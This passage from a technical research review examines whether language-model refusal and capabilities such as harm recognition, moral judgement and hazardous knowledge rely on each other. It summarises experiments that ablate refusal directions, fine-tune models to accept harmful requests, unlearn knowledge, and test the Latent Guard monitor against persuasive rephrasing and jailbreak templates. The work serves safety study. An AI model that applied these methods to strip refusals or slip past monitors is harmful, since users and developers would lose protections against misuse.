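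With harmless requests, adding the harm direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. The version with harmful requests is closer to a test of dependence, because Zhao and colleagues subtracted the directions instead of adding them. Subtracting the harm direction changed the answers to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction left them at "Certainly", which they take to mean that the judgement of harm had survived. But subtracting the refusal direction also tended to produce "Certainly" for harmless requests. A model that could no longer recognise harm might therefore have given the same answer, so this result is little evidence of whether recognition survives.

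The test gave mixed results on other models. When Reblitz-Richardson added the harm direction to Qwen2.5-14B, 33% of its replies flipped. His result for Llama-3.1-8B failed the random control described earlier, so he bases the causal claim on Qwen.

### Training a model to accept harmful requests

In these models, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so losing the refusal signal at the last marker cannot by itself alter the harm signal at the end of the request. However, the model uses the same weights at both positions, so further training could damage both signals at once.

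Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples to accept harmful requests. The models then accepted harmful requests outside the training set. Their average harm score on those requests, measured at the last token of the request, barely changed, and the number of training examples made little difference. Training removed the refusals but largely preserved harm recognition, so $D(C\mid B)$ for harm recognition would be close to zero.

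But the refusal representation at the last marker barely changed either. The models had stopped refusing even though their activations still contained the signal that normally goes with a refusal, so the training seems to have acted on a link that comes after both the harm and refusal signals. The experiment is good evidence that harm recognition doesn't need the model to refuse, but it didn't test whether harm recognition needs the refusal signal, which was still present.

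The fine-tuning was also small and narrow, and Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only to the kind they tested. Fine-tuning on more data might change the earlier activations too. For a monitor to keep working, harmful requests must still score high and harmless ones must still score low.

### The Latent Guard monitor

Latent Guard uses the harm score $s$ as a monitor. It averages $s$ over all layers at the last token of the request and flags the request if the average is positive. The reference points come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The model computes the required activations anyway, so the check adds almost no computation and finishes before the answer begins.

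Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model of eight billion parameters that its developers trained to classify unsafe requests. They used requests that the chat models themselves had got wrong. Each cell gives the accuracy of Latent Guard first and of Llama Guard 3 second, in per cent:

| Requests the model had got wrong | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
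| Harmful, with an adversarial string of tokens attached | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, rephrased to be persuasive | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, placed inside a jailbreak template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful and undisguised, but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless, but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

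Latent Guard did better in eleven of the fifteen comparisons and worse in three. In Qwen2, however, it missed 45% of the undisguised harmful requests that the model had accepted. In those missed cases, recognition seems to have failed along with refusal, so a monitor had nothing to detect. Persuasive rephrasing had a similar effect in all three models, and Zhao and colleagues found that it sometimes moved the harm score below zero.

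Some of the misses may come from Latent Guard's cut-off, which is zero for every model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best value may not be zero because the groups overlap. Even so, a monitor that doesn't depend on refusal can fail when a disguise prevents recognition.

### Losses in models that reason first

Models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to lose more than ordinary chat models do when refusal directions are removed. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) removed these directions from four reasoning models: two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B. They estimated one direction from the end of the prompt and another by averaging over all the reasoning tokens. They then measured compliance, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), on 24 requests that all four models had refused. Removing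 the end-of-prompt direction raised the average score to between 0.29 and 0.82, and removing the reasoning direction raised it to between 0.50 and 0.89.

They then tested general competence on three sets of harmless problems: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and BBEH Mini (mixed reasoning tasks). Accuracy fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, typically by 5–30% of the original score. If the removal had no effect and each result were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more of the twelve would fall about 2% of the time. The results aren't fully independent, since each model took all three tests, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

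Normalising makes the losses on GPQA larger, because guessing gets 25% of its four-option questions right. A fall from 60% to 51%, for example, would be a relative loss of 15% but a normalised drop of 0.26. The two measures are about the same for AIME, where guessing almost never works.

The losses alone don't show that reasoning needs refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general capability, but they report no random-direction control for these tests, so we can't compute $\tilde D$. Removing a random direction might do similar damage, because the removal affects every token of the written reasoning, and small disturbances across several thousand tokens could add up in a way they wouldn't in a one-word answer.

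The reasoning direction that Yamaguchi and colleagues removed for the competence tests may also contain more than refusal. It is the average difference between reasoning that led to refusal and reasoning that led to compliance. Reasoning that ends in refusal tends to be about the request and the rules, while reasoning that ends in compliance is about how to do the task. The difference could therefore include something like "working on a problem", and removing that would hurt performance in mathematics even if mathematics has nothing to do with refusal. Comparing reasoning that ends in refusal with reasoning of similar length and style that ends in a harmless answer would help to separate refusal from problem-solving.

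Unfinished answers could explain a smaller part of the loss. After this direction was removed, a larger share of the reasoning traces on the harmful requests hit the token limit before finishing in all four models. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the share rose from 0.5% to 2.7%. If the same happened on the harder AIME problems, the models would have lost marks for unfinished answers, even on problems they could have solved.

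The results for GPT-OSS-20B conflict with those of Reblitz-Richardson, who turned few refusals into coherent answers by removing either direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing either direction raised compliance, but that removing the end-of-prompt direction left 39.9% of traces unfinished, compared with 4.1% for the direction averaged over the reasoning. The two groups estimated their directions from different requests and judged the output differently, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, the competence losses in this model are weak evidence of any dependence.

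### Entanglement in the weights

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* is the strongest statement of the view that safety and capability can't be separated. It tests five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. The experiments take the difference in weights between a base model and its aligned version, and split it into directions ranked by how much of the difference they account for. If safety had its own subspace, the top directions should affect harmful behaviour more than they affect ordinary skills.

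The first experiment used two sets of fine-tuned models, one trained on mathematics problems and the other on harmful answers. It kept only the part of each fine-tuning change that lay along the chosen directions. The top directions made the mathematics models better at mathematics and the harmful models more harmful than random directions did, but the margins were sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two kinds of random control. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.90, between the controls' 1.92 and 1.83.

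In the second experiment, one fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the top directions from the resulting change lowered harmfulness and mathematical accuracy together. It lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did and reduced harmfulness no faster, so it was a worse way to filter out the harmful part of the training.

Both experiments test a defence, and neither removes refusal from a finished model and measures the remaining capability. They also rank directions in the weights by size, which could easily miss refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo's activations vary less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of comparable random directions. That result is about activations, but if the part of the weights that controls refusal is similarly small, it would rank far from the top. The general influence of the top directions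 is therefore compatible with the clean removal of refusal from OLMo and Qwen2.5.

A theoretical result also suggests that the search may have taken place in the wrong space. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves that, under an idealised account of how activations arise, a search among these features can recover the safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while a search in the original space can't reduce the error below a certain level. This gives a reason why a linear search could fail even if a recoverable safety subspace exists, but it doesn't establish that any real model has one, because the proof depends on the idealised account.

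### Hazardous knowledge

These experiments measure moral judgement, harm recognition, mathematics and general reasoning. None directly tests whether hazardous knowledge survives the removal of refusal, the question that matters most for misuse. GPQA comes closest because it includes advanced chemistry and biology, but a model could keep its ordinary chemistry and lose particular hazardous facts, or the reverse.

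Compliance scores don't fill the gap. The one that Yamaguchi and colleagues use combines three ratings from a second model, with refusal counted as 1 or 0 and the other two rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

The formula has no term for accuracy. Detailed, confidently worded instructions that would never work can get the maximum score, so a high score shows that the model has stopped refusing and can write fluently on the subject. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison, described earlier, measured accuracy and found little loss, but its testers got past the refusals without removing them.

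A direct test would ask the model the same questions about hazardous facts before and after removing refusal, and check the answers against a key. The intact model may refuse some of the questions, which would distort the baseline. Suppose it refuses 30% of a four-option test and gets 70% of the rest right. If refusals count as errors, it scores 49%. After the removal, it answers everything and gets 66% right. This is a gain of 17 points, or a normalised drop of −0.71, which would suggest that removing refusal improved the model's knowledge. But if the intact model would have got 70% of the refused questions right too, the true baseline is 70%, and the removal lowered the score by 4 points, a normalised drop of 0.09.

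The experimenter can avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four options instead of scoring a written answer. A second test, with ordinary science questions of the same difficulty, would show whether a loss is specific to hazardous knowledge. If both scores fell by 4 points, the likely cause would be that removing refusal damaged the model generally, not that hazardous knowledge in particular depends on refusal.

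## Testing whether the refusal needs the capability

Researchers have removed refusal from many models, but they have much less often removed a capability and then measured refusal. Three kinds of experiment can test whether refusal needs the capability, each in a different sense of "need". Researchers can train a model without the capability and then try to teach it to refuse, erase the capability from a finished model and check whether it still refuses, or leave the model intact and find out what information it uses when it refuses.

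### Teaching refusal to a model that never learned medicine

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse medical questions without medical knowledge. They compared two ways of filtering medical content out of educational web pages. A document filter drops every page that a classifier considers medical, while a token filter keeps the page and drops only the medical words and phrases. The choice of filter matters because medical content is spread thinly across many pages. Only about 23% of the pages had no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens on the pages that the document filter dropped were not medical.

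The token filter came in two forms. Removal replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw the token. Loss masking left the token in the input but didn't train the model to predict it, so the model may still have learned some medicine from context.

Token removal kept out the most medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford estimated that an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the training computation used for a 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal to predict medical text equally well. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying and social media as causes.

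Rathi and Radford then trained these models to refuse medical questions. The training examples paired everyday health questions with one-sentence refusals, and ordinary requests with normal answers. They then gave the models new questions of both kinds and had another model judge which answers were refusals. They ran the refusal training three times with different random seeds. In a second version, the models learned to refuse with a single special marker instead of a sentence.

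| Pretraining text | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of ordinary requests | Result with a single marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens removed | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase | Many more medical refusals than the unfiltered model |
| Medical tokens masked from the loss | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Practically none | Level with the unfiltered model |
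| Medical documents removed | Only slightly above its rate for ordinary requests | Almost as frequent as its medical refusals | Slightly behind the unfiltered model |

The model that knew the least medicine therefore learned to refuse medical questions best. If $b_0$ is the unfiltered model's refusal rate and the floor is zero, the normalised drop is

$$D(B\mid C) = \frac{b_0 - 2b_0}{b_0} = -1$$

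A negative score means that refusal was better without the knowledge. But the formula is meant to compare one model before and after a removal, and these two models were trained separately. The score of −1 therefore describes how well a model can learn to refuse, not whether a finished model would keep its refusals if the knowledge were removed.

The doubling means that the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the new medical questions, even after training to refuse them, since no refusal rate can exceed 100%. The training was fairly weak, and the experiment compares how much each model learned from it. Longer or better refusal training might have brought all the models close to 100% and hidden the difference.

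The document filter's poor result is harder to explain, because the filter removed less knowledge than token removal did. If refusal simply required medical knowledge, the document-filtered model should have refused better than the token-filtered one. Perhaps a model can learn to refuse a topic it knows well or has never seen, but has trouble with one it partly knows. The poor result also depends partly on the form of the refusal, because the same kind of model did almost as well as the unfiltered one when it only had to produce a marker. The three seeds repeated the refusal training but apparently not the pretraining, so chance variation in one pretraining run could also have contributed.

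### Refusing what looks unfamiliar

Rathi and Radford think a model can refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know because it learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A word like "thrombus" stands out to a model that has never learned to predict it, and the model only has to refuse when something stands out, which doesn't require knowing the subject.

Two probe experiments fit this explanation. Linear probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford then tested a finer distinction within medicine by training probes on 61-million-parameter models to tell neurology research papers from infectious disease papers. Probes on the token-filtered models did substantially worse than probes on either the unfiltered model or the document-filtered one.

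This loss matters for dangerous subjects, where a developer usually wants the model to refuse a small hazardous part and answer the rest. If the filter removes all of virology, a model that refuses unfamiliar words will refuse both a student asking how vaccines work and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. A filter that removes only the hazardous part would avoid this, because the unfamiliar material would then be nearly the same as the hazardous material, but the filter would have to be very precise. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several filtered subjects, though it is enough when the model should refuse whatever it can't answer.

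The ordinary requests in the test were also easy to tell apart from the medical ones, because they covered subjects the model had seen in training. A harder test would include harmless questions on other subjects missing from the training text, such as the rules of an obscure card game. If the model refused those too, it would have learned to refuse unfamiliar subjects in general rather than medicine in particular.

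Veiled requests pose the opposite problem. The request to keep cash deposits below the reporting threshold contains no unusual words, so nothing in it would be unfamiliar to a model without the relevant knowledge. The health questions in the experiment mostly name their subject openly, so they resemble blatant requests, which a model can plausibly refuse without that knowledge.

### Why toxicity gives the opposite result

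Experiments on toxic language suggest the opposite. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that increasing the amount of toxic text in pretraining data gave models a clearer internal concept of toxicity and made their behaviour easier to control afterwards. Rathi and Radford cite this paper and an earlier one for the related finding that models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at classifying new text as toxic.

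Rathi and Radford see no contradiction, because an insult consists mostly of ordinary words that appear many times in the model's training data in harmless contexts. Filtering out toxic text leaves those words familiar and removes only the examples that would have taught the model what they mean in combination.

This would also explain the distinction O'Brien and colleagues drew in *Deep Ignorance* between propensities and scientific facts, though it suggests a slightly different boundary, which may depend on whether the harmful material has distinctive wording. Pathogen biology has its own vocabulary, so a model can refuse requests about it without knowing the biology. Financial fraud also depends on facts, but people can describe it in everyday words, so filtering it out of the training data might weaken refusals, as filtering out toxicity does.

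Testing this prediction would require filtering out two subjects, one with a specialised vocabulary and one without, and then applying the same refusal training to both. The evidence so far suggests that refusal does not strictly need the capability, since a model can learn to refuse a whole subject without knowing it, at least at 1.8 billion parameters and with medicine standing in for something dangerous. But the model may well need that knowledge to learn to separate harmful from harmless requests within the subject, or to catch harm expressed in ordinary words.

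### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

The filtering experiments don't show what happens when a developer deletes knowledge that a finished model's refusals may already rely on.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied an unlearning method called representation misdirection. The method trains the model further to push its activations for texts on the unwanted topic towards a chosen target, while holding its activations for other texts in place. The target is usually a random direction, which works like noise and keeps the model from using what it knows about that topic. They asked what happens when the target instead represents a concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal.

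They made two chat models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. One version of the target adds a direction to the original activations, and the other removes one. The hazardous-knowledge score is accuracy on the WMDP benchmark, whose questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The refusal rates come from searching the answers for stock phrases. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a combination the main results leave out.

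| Model | Change to the activations for the unwanted texts | Hazardous knowledge | Refusals of ordinary requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 54.4 | 8.6 | 90.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | Random direction added | 26.0 | 9.6 | – |
| Zephyr-7B | Refusal direction added | 26.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Zephyr-7B | Random direction removed | 52.1 | – | 82.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | Refusal direction removed | 36.8 | – | 49.0 |
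| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.7 | 3.8 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Random direction added | 34.0 | 4.8 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal direction added | 31.8 | 100.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Random direction removed | 57.5 | – | 98.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal direction removed | 38.4 | – | 1.9 |

The random-direction results don't show whether refusal survives the loss of hazardous knowledge, because neither adding nor removing a random direction combined a real loss of knowledge with a test on harmful requests. Adding one suppressed about 97% of Zephyr's above-chance knowledge score and 73% of Llama's, but Dang and colleagues then measured refusals of ordinary requests, and the entries for harmful requests are dashes. Removing one left refusals of harmful requests nearly unchanged, but it also left the knowledge nearly unchanged.

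When trained to remove the refusal direction, Llama lost about 60% of its above-chance knowledge and almost all of its refusals. The training targeted refusal directly, so refusal would probably have fallen whatever happened to the knowledge, and the two losses together don't show that refusal needs hazardous knowledge. In Zephyr, the same training removed about 60% of the above-chance knowledge but only 46% of the refusals.

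Results with another target, truthfulness, suggest that the choice of direction matters more than the lost knowledge. When Dang and colleagues added a truthfulness direction, Zephyr's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 55.0 to 62.3, and its score on hazardous knowledge fell to 28.2. A random direction suppressed slightly more knowledge but left the truthfulness score at 55.9.

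A random target isn't always neutral, though. In a sentiment test, another model, Mistral-7B, gave no valid answer for 93.2% of positive texts after unlearning with a random direction. Experimenters should therefore try several random targets before attributing a change in refusal to the loss of knowledge.

The name "refusal direction" may be misleading. Dang and colleagues found the direction by training a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests, so it could partly represent harm recognition, which Zhao and colleagues found to be a separate signal from refusal. Llama's fall from 98.1% to 1.9% would be strong evidence that its refusals depend on recognising harm if removing the direction disabled harm recognition, but irrelevant to that question if it disabled only the decision to refuse. Testing whether the altered model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones would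 help show which it disabled.

The unlearning may also mask knowledge instead of erasing it, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge about their method. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the same. They unlearned medicine in their own models using a random target, then retrained them on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to regain the lost ability as the model trained with token removal. If the knowledge is still in the weights, refusal may still depend on it.

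### Refusal in the erased subject and refusal in general

When a developer erases a model's knowledge of one subject, a test that covers harmful requests in all subjects can miss a loss of refusal in that one. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in every subject. After the developer erases its knowledge of hazardous biology, it refuses 40% of harmful biology requests and 88% of the others. The normalised drop in biology is $(90-40)/90 = 0.56$, so refusal there depended heavily on the erased knowledge. But if only one request in twenty is about biology, the overall refusal rate falls to 85.6%, a normalised drop of 0.05.

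Filling in the dashes in the table would therefore answer only part of the question. Dang and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a general collection. If a model had still refused those requests after losing its knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, that would mostly show that it doesn't need to know about pathogens to refuse a request about something else. A good test would use both blatant and veiled harmful requests about the erased subject, each paired with a closely matched harmless one.

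The matched harmless questions matter because erasing knowledge can also make a model decline more often. A model may decline a question because the question is harmful or because the model doesn't know the answer, and a classifier that looks for phrases like "I can't help" may count both as refusals.

### Refusing and not knowing

Some models seem to decline to answer by default when they don't recognise what a question is about. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a default refusal circuit in a language model. Features that indicate a known person or thing suppress the circuit, and the model answers. When those features suppress it by mistake, the model makes something up.

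This suggests how erasing knowledge could increase refusals. Unlearning might stop the model from recognising the name of a toxin, and the model would then return to its default of declining. It would decline both harmful and harmless questions about the toxin because it didn't recognise the name, not because of any harm. If a user pasted in a page about the toxin, a model that had declined only because it lacked the facts might then answer, while one that had declined because the request was harmful should still decline.

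In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan tested whether refusing harmful requests and declining to answer for lack of knowledge share a direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the direction for safety refusal cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. The model still declined to answer when it lacked the knowledge, and the change in that rate, from 82% to 88%, was not statistically significant. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.049 across the layers, with a maximum of 0.183. The corresponding directions in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were also close to perpendicular.

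This is good evidence that "I don't know" responses don't need the safety direction, but weaker evidence that safety refusal doesn't need the "I don't know" signal. Although a probe could detect that signal perfectly at one layer, removing the corresponding direction had little effect on the "I don't know" behaviour, so Aaliyan had no clean way to test whether safety refusal survives without it.

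Itai and colleagues found that declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety interact in Qwen3-4B. They built pairs of questions that share a template and differ in the phrase that should make the model decline. For missing knowledge, one question named something real, such as a novel, and the other something fictional. For safety, one asked for something harmful and the other for something harmless. They computed a steering direction for each kind of refusal from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. Steering along the missing-knowledge direction changed how often the model declined safety questions, and steering along the safety direction changed how often it declined questions about fictional things. Random directions had no effect. In one example, steering against the safety direction led the model to invent an actress for a character who doesn't exist.

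The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Itai and colleagues report a cosine of 0.190 between the two most effective directions, barely above the largest value that Aaliyan measured. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.190 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the overlap is still small. The studies differ more in their interventions than in these angles. Aaliyan removed a direction, whereas Itai and colleagues pushed the activations a fixed distance along it, which can take them well past neutral. A strong push along a direction may affect a behaviour that would survive removing that direction. The studies also used different models.

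Even a partial overlap between the signals for unknown things and safety refusal complicates the unlearning experiments. If training pushes a model's activations towards the region for unknown things, its safety refusals may shift even if they didn't depend on the erased knowledge. To tell whether the overlap or the lost knowledge caused the shift, an experimenter could count admissions of ignorance separately from refusals on grounds of harm, then test whether the refusals persist when the prompt supplies the missing facts.

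### Removing moral judgement

Reblitz-Richardson tried removing moral judgement more directly in OLMo 3, using the projection mentioned earlier. The projection changed 12 of 100 decisions, all towards refusal, raising the refusal rate from 62% to 74%. The 95% interval for the rise is 6 to 19 percentage points.

Removing the direction didn't impair moral judgement. Accuracy on 120 forced-choice questions was 74.2% before and 75.8% after. The normalised drop of $(0.62-0.74)/0.62 = -0.19$ therefore can't be a measure of $D(B\mid C)$, or show that moral judgement had been suppressing refusal, because the experiment left the capability in place and removed only a direction named after it. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the direction carries moral content into the refusal decision or lies close to the refusal mechanism. He suggests checking whether the decisions that changed were originally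 the ones nearest the borderline.

There is little evidence on whether refusal needs the capability, in the ordinary sense of "need". None of these experiments removed hazardous knowledge and then tested refusals on the same subject, and the attempt to remove moral judgement failed. Llama's loss of refusal in the unlearning experiment could mean that refusal needs harm recognition, if the direction represented harm recognition.

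### The interchange sweep on OLMo 3

Interchange patching avoids the problem of removal by leaving the capability in place. It tests the weakest sense of "need", which is whether the current model uses certain information when it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether OLMo 3 bases its refusals on broad moral content or something narrower.

He started with pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, worded as similarly as possible. The first run used 23 pairs. For a replication, he wrote 48 more, checked whether the model told the two requests in each pair apart, and kept the 19 pairs that passed, giving 42 in all.

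He also built a ranked list of moral directions. He took pairs of moral and neutral texts, computed the differences between their activations, and found the directions along which these differences vary most. The top $k$ directions span a subspace, and each larger subspace contains the smaller ones. He used $k$ = 1, 3, 8 and 16. These directions differ from the three he built from his three collections of texts, though he intended both sets to capture moral content.

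He then copied content from one twin's run into the other's. The full exchange replaces an activation $h$ with its counterpart $h_{\text{twin}}$. The restricted exchange replaces only the part inside the subspace:

$$h' = h + B_k B_k^{\top}\,(h_{\text{twin}} - h)$$

where the columns of $B_k$ are the top $k$ moral directions, perpendicular and of length one. If a readout depends mostly on moral content, the restricted exchange should move it almost as far as the full one. If it depends on something else, the restricted exchange should do very little.

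Finally, he measured how far each exchange moved two readouts at the last token before the answer, one along the refusal direction and one along the direction for moral judgement. The restricted-transfer coefficient compares the two exchanges:

$$R_r(k) = \frac{\text{change in readout } r \text{ from the restricted exchange}}{\text{change in readout } r \text{ from the full exchange}}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the subspace carries everything the readout uses and 0 if it carries none of it. In the first 23 pairs, for example, the full exchange changed the refusal readout by −0.0833. Exchanging only the part in the three directions from his collections changed it by −0.0282, so the coefficient is $0.0282/0.0833 = 0.34$. A random subspace of the same size changed it by −0.0005, a coefficient below 0.01.

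### What OLMo's refusal uses

The sweep gave these coefficients, with 95% intervals for refusal over the pooled pairs:

| Moral directions exchanged | Refusal, all 42 pairs | Refusal, first 23 pairs | Refusal, 19 new pairs | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
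| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

As the subspace widens, moral judgement responds to more of it, while refusal's response levels off after three directions. Exchanging a single harm direction gave a refusal coefficient of 0.33, slightly higher than the coefficient from exchanging all sixteen moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal uses the model's recognition of harm and little of its other moral content. OLMo's moral judgement responds to that other content, so the model does have it.

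The moral and neutral texts differ most along the first moral direction, but that direction contributes almost nothing to either readout. A direction can account for much of the variation in the activations even if the model does not use it for the decision. An experimenter who tested only this direction would have concluded that neither refusal nor judgement uses moral content.

The gap between refusal and judgement is less certain than it looks from the two columns. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the gap at each number of directions. For a related comparison of the two coefficients, he estimates a difference of 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. He estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. He relies instead on the levelling-off, which appeared in both sets of pairs, and on the intervals for refusal lying below the judgement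 curve. The intervals are below the curve at 8 and 16 directions, but at 3 directions the interval reaches 0.48, above the judgement coefficient of 0.46. The replication also added new pairs only for refusal, so the judgement results still lack a replication.

The harm direction also explains less of OLMo's refusal than the conclusion implies, though it explains more than broad moral content does. Its coefficient of 0.33 leaves two thirds of refusal's response unaccounted for. Even if the harm direction and the sixteen moral directions carried entirely separate information and their effects added up, together they would account for only 57%. The rest must come from other differences between the twins, perhaps their topic or wording. Consistent with this, Reblitz-Richardson could not label any of the ten most important attention heads that write the refusal signal as carrying mainly harm or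 mainly moral content.

The readouts are also internal, so these results may not carry over to what OLMo writes.

### Llama and Qwen

The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B. When Reblitz-Richardson ran the exchange at layer 12, the moral subspace accounted for 0.85 of the refusal response and 0.79 of the judgement response. The harm direction alone accounted for 0.59 of the refusal response. Llama's refusal therefore seems to use about as much moral content as its moral judgement does.

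He used layer 12 because the full exchange hardly moved Llama's refusal readout at layer 16, where he had tested OLMo, so calculating the coefficient there would have meant dividing by almost zero. At layer 12, OLMo's coefficients were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much narrower gap than at layer 16. The two models still differ greatly in refusal, but the gap between refusal and judgement within OLMo depends a good deal on the layer.

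Reblitz-Richardson tested whether Llama's "broad moral content" is just harm spread over several directions by measuring how much of the moral content driving Llama's refusal lies along harm directions. One harm direction covered 3.6% of it, and four covered 21%. But four directions built from positive and negative sentiment covered 24%, so the overlap is not specific to harm.

Qwen2.5-7B falls between OLMo and Llama. Over 19 pairs, its refusal coefficient was 0.54 (0.42 to 0.69) with sixteen moral directions, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction. Fewer than 1% of his statistical resamples reproduced OLMo's pattern, which makes that pattern unlikely for Qwen. But the gap between refusal and judgement was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25. That interval is too wide to show whether Qwen's refusal uses moral content as broadly as Llama's, so he classes the result as undecided.

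Whether refusal needs the capability, in the weakest sense of "need", therefore depends on the model. OLMo's refusal uses harm recognition and some moral content, and Llama's uses much more. Neither result shows that refusal would fail without this content, because a model may be able to use cruder cues instead.

The sweep also doesn't test whether refusal uses hazardous knowledge, because a model can tell twins like the embezzlement pair apart by their wording. That test would need twins that only someone who knows the field could tell apart, such as two plans for depositing cash, one of which happens to keep every deposit just under the reporting threshold.

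## When an apparent asymmetry comes from the measurement

A model can stop refusing but keep a capability even if both rely equally on the same parts of the network, because refusal may fail after less damage to those parts. The surviving capability therefore doesn't show that it can do without whatever refusal uses. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee, who may be unable to run but still walk normally, although walking needs the knee too.

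### Two thresholds on one resource

Suppose that 100 components of a network together carry the harm signal. Refusal depends on this signal and nothing else, and so does the ability to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal needs a strong signal because it has to overcome the model's training to be helpful, while sorting works with a weak one. After an experimenter removes $x$ components, the surviving shares of refusal and sorting are

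$$R(x) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{50 - x}{40}\right), \qquad S(x) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{90 - x}{40}\right)$$

where clip keeps each result between 0 and 1. The table adds a harder sorting test, with subtler requests, whose score starts to fall at once and reaches chance when 30 components are gone. All the numbers are invented.

| Components removed | Refusal left | Easy sorting left | Hard sorting left |
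|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 30 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 70 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ending refusal takes the removal of at least 50 components, which leaves easy sorting intact, so $D(C\mid B) = 0$. Ending easy sorting takes the removal of 90, which also ends refusal, so $D(B\mid C) = 1$. The difference $A$ is 1, which looks like a perfect one-way dependence, although both functions use exactly the same components.

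The order reverses with the hard test. Removing 30 components ends hard sorting but leaves half of the refusals, so $D(B\mid C) = 0.5$. Removing 50 ends refusal, with hard sorting already gone, so $D(C\mid B) = 1$ and $A = -0.5$. The function that fails first looks dependent on the other, and the difficulty of the test can determine which one fails first.

The first result is still useful to anyone who wants to know what else a model would lose if refusal were removed, because the model can still do easy sorting after losing 50 components. But the result doesn't show that refusal has a separate link of its own, and a developer who believed it did might try to protect a gate that doesn't exist.

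An experimenter can expose the mistake by measuring a full dose-response curve, removing more components after refusal has gone and testing both functions at every step. If refusal had a separate gate, sorting would stay at 100% even after the whole gate was gone, but here it falls to zero. Each step needs a matched random control, because removing enough of any network eventually makes it fail.

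Ablating the direction at half strength in Llama-3.1-8B reduced moral judgement but not the refusal rate. Refusal may only have been less sensitive to the ablation, but an experimenter who had tested no other strength could have concluded that judgement uses the direction and refusal doesn't.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, faced this problem long before researchers began ablating language models. They call it a single dissociation when damage impairs one task and spares another. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes Hans-Lukas Teuber's 1955 warning that such a result might mean only that the impaired task is more vulnerable to damage.

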